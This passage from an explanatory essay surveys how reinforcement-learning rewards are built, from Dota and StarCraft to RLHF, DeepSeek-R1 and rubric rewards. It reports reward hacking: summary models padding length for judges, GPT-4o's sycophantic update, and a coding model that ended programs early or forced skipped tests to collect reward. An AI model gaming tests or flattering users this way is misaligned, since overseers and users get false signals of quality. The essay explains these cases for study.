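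The fourth step is doubtful because a reward model is a proxy. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* defines a proxy as unhackable if switching to a policy that scores higher on it never lowers the true reward. If the agent can choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, no proxy is unhackable unless one of the two rewards is constant or both rank all policies identically, as with potential-based shaping. The result applies to both hand-written and learned rewards. It shows that a policy that exploits the proxy exists, but not that training will find it.

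Learning a reward from human comparisons took less work than writing one for the backflip, but this may not be true for harder tasks. OpenAI Five played 180 years of games a day. If people had watched 0.5% of that, the same share as in the Atari tests, they would have had to view about a year of clips for each day of training. A far smaller share might have been enough, but nobody tested this. OpenAI's staff wrote the Dota reward once and made only small changes to it.

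### Rewards from human replays

AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for StarCraft II, was a compromise between the two approaches. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a main reward that depended only on the result, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. AlphaStar also received rewards for following a human player's strategy.

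The system took a recorded human game and extracted the order in which the player constructed buildings and units, along with totals of what the player had produced by the end. The agent earned extra reward the closer its own game came to this record. The system compared construction orders by how many changes would turn one into the other, and totals by how many entries differed. Each type of extra reward was active only 25% of the time, so the agent did not always have to copy people.

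These rewards were based on similarity to human play, which the engineers decided how to measure. They required no human comparisons and no table of values for each event. Vinyals and colleagues found human data critical to good performance, because agents playing at random rarely find a workable strategy in StarCraft.

OpenAI could have tried something similar with recordings of Dota games, but it used human data only to vary the items its heroes bought. Unlike a reward for winning, a reward for copying people can discourage strategies that people have not tried, such as OpenAI Five's habit of giving early gold to support heroes. This may be why AlphaStar's designers made the imitation rewards only part of the total.

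### Summaries and chatbots

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used human judgments as rewards to train language models, and reports that others had already done this for translation and dialogue systems. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI then applied the approach to summaries in *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, which reports that a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback beat a 12-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Judges also preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset.

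Much of this work went into collecting reliable judgments. A review also titled *Learning to summarize with human feedback* notes that OpenAI hired a few contractors instead of using anonymous workers from an online marketplace. Schulman told TalkRL that in a later OpenAI project, which trained a model to answer questions using a web browser, comparing two answers might take half an hour. The team trained the model only on which answer the person preferred. They had also collected ratings of accuracy and coherence, but using them made little difference.

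Language models avoid two difficulties that OpenAI Five faced. The person judges the whole response, so the reward comes right after it, with no 45-minute game between an action and its result. Schulman also explained that the model is already very capable before this training, so the policy has to change only a little. That may be why a fixed set of human judgments works better for language models than it did in Pong, where the agent started untrained and soon reached situations that nobody had judged.

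The people who judged OpenAI's summaries tended to prefer longer ones, and the models learned to write summaries of the maximum length allowed. When OpenAI controlled for length, people preferred the models' summaries by a smaller margin. Schulman said on TalkRL that such consistent biases worried him more than random errors, which a large amount of data can make up for. He also said that a policy will eventually find inputs on which the reward model is wrong, because training searches for whatever scores highly.

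Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The scores given by the large model rose at first and then fell, while those given by the smaller model kept rising. Increasing the smaller models' size or training data delayed the fall.

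In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its widely used GPT-4o model within days because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check. The problem came partly from how OpenAI combined the rewards, a decision similar to choosing the weights in the Dota table.

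### Answers that a program can check

For mathematics and programming, some developers have gone back to rewards computed by a program. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with two rewards. One was for correct answers, which a program checked by comparing the final result of a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code on test cases. The other was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. During training, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

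DeepSeek-AI said it did not use a neural reward model because it had found that such a model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because training one takes extra computation and complicates the process. It had also tried a learned form of reward shaping, in which a separate model rewarded each step of the reasoning. It gave this up because it was hard to define a step or tell whether one was correct, and easy for the policy to exploit the model's mistakes.

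DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training was close to training OpenAI Five on wins alone. It was practical partly because the language model could already solve some of the problems before this training began.

Checkable rewards were also in use in 2026. *COSAC* and *s³* reward teams of language models for correct answers. *s³* adds a small penalty for long texts, which works against the kind of length bias that human judges introduced into OpenAI's summaries.

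Programs that check answers can also make mistakes. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that was learning to write code that passes tests. The model learned to end the program before all the tests had run and still get the reward. It also learned to raise an error that made the testing software skip tests. As with CoastRunners, the developers could state the goal clearly, but the program that measured it had a flaw. They could fix the flaw once they found it, which is usually easier than correcting a bias spread throughout a neural network.

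Most requests to a chatbot have no single answer to check. In a later stage of training DeepSeek-R1, the model it released alongside DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI therefore used a reward model trained on preferences to score responses to general requests.

### Rubrics for open-ended answers

Another option is a rubric, a list of specific things a good answer should or should not contain. In *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for judging answers in 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is its total points divided by the highest possible total.

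For example, suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and deducts 8 for recommending an unsafe drug. An answer that recommends the ambulance and the drug but doesn't ask how long the pain has lasted would score (10 − 8)/15, or 13%.

HealthBench's rubrics were designed to test models, but developers can also use rubrics for training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a rubric for each training question in medicine and science. Each criterion had a label, such as essential or optional, that determined its weight. The policy's reward was either the weighted share of criteria its answer met or a single score from a judge model given the whole rubric.

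These rubrics resemble OpenAI's table of Dota events in that experts, or a language model in their place, list what usually makes a result good, and the reward adds up the points. But a program could detect a fallen tower with certainty, whereas a language model has to judge whether an answer gives clear advice. The policy could therefore exploit the judge's mistakes as well as gaps in the list. Rubrics also lack an independent measure like OpenAI's win rate, so a developer has to ask physicians to read the answers to find out whether a higher score means better medical advice.
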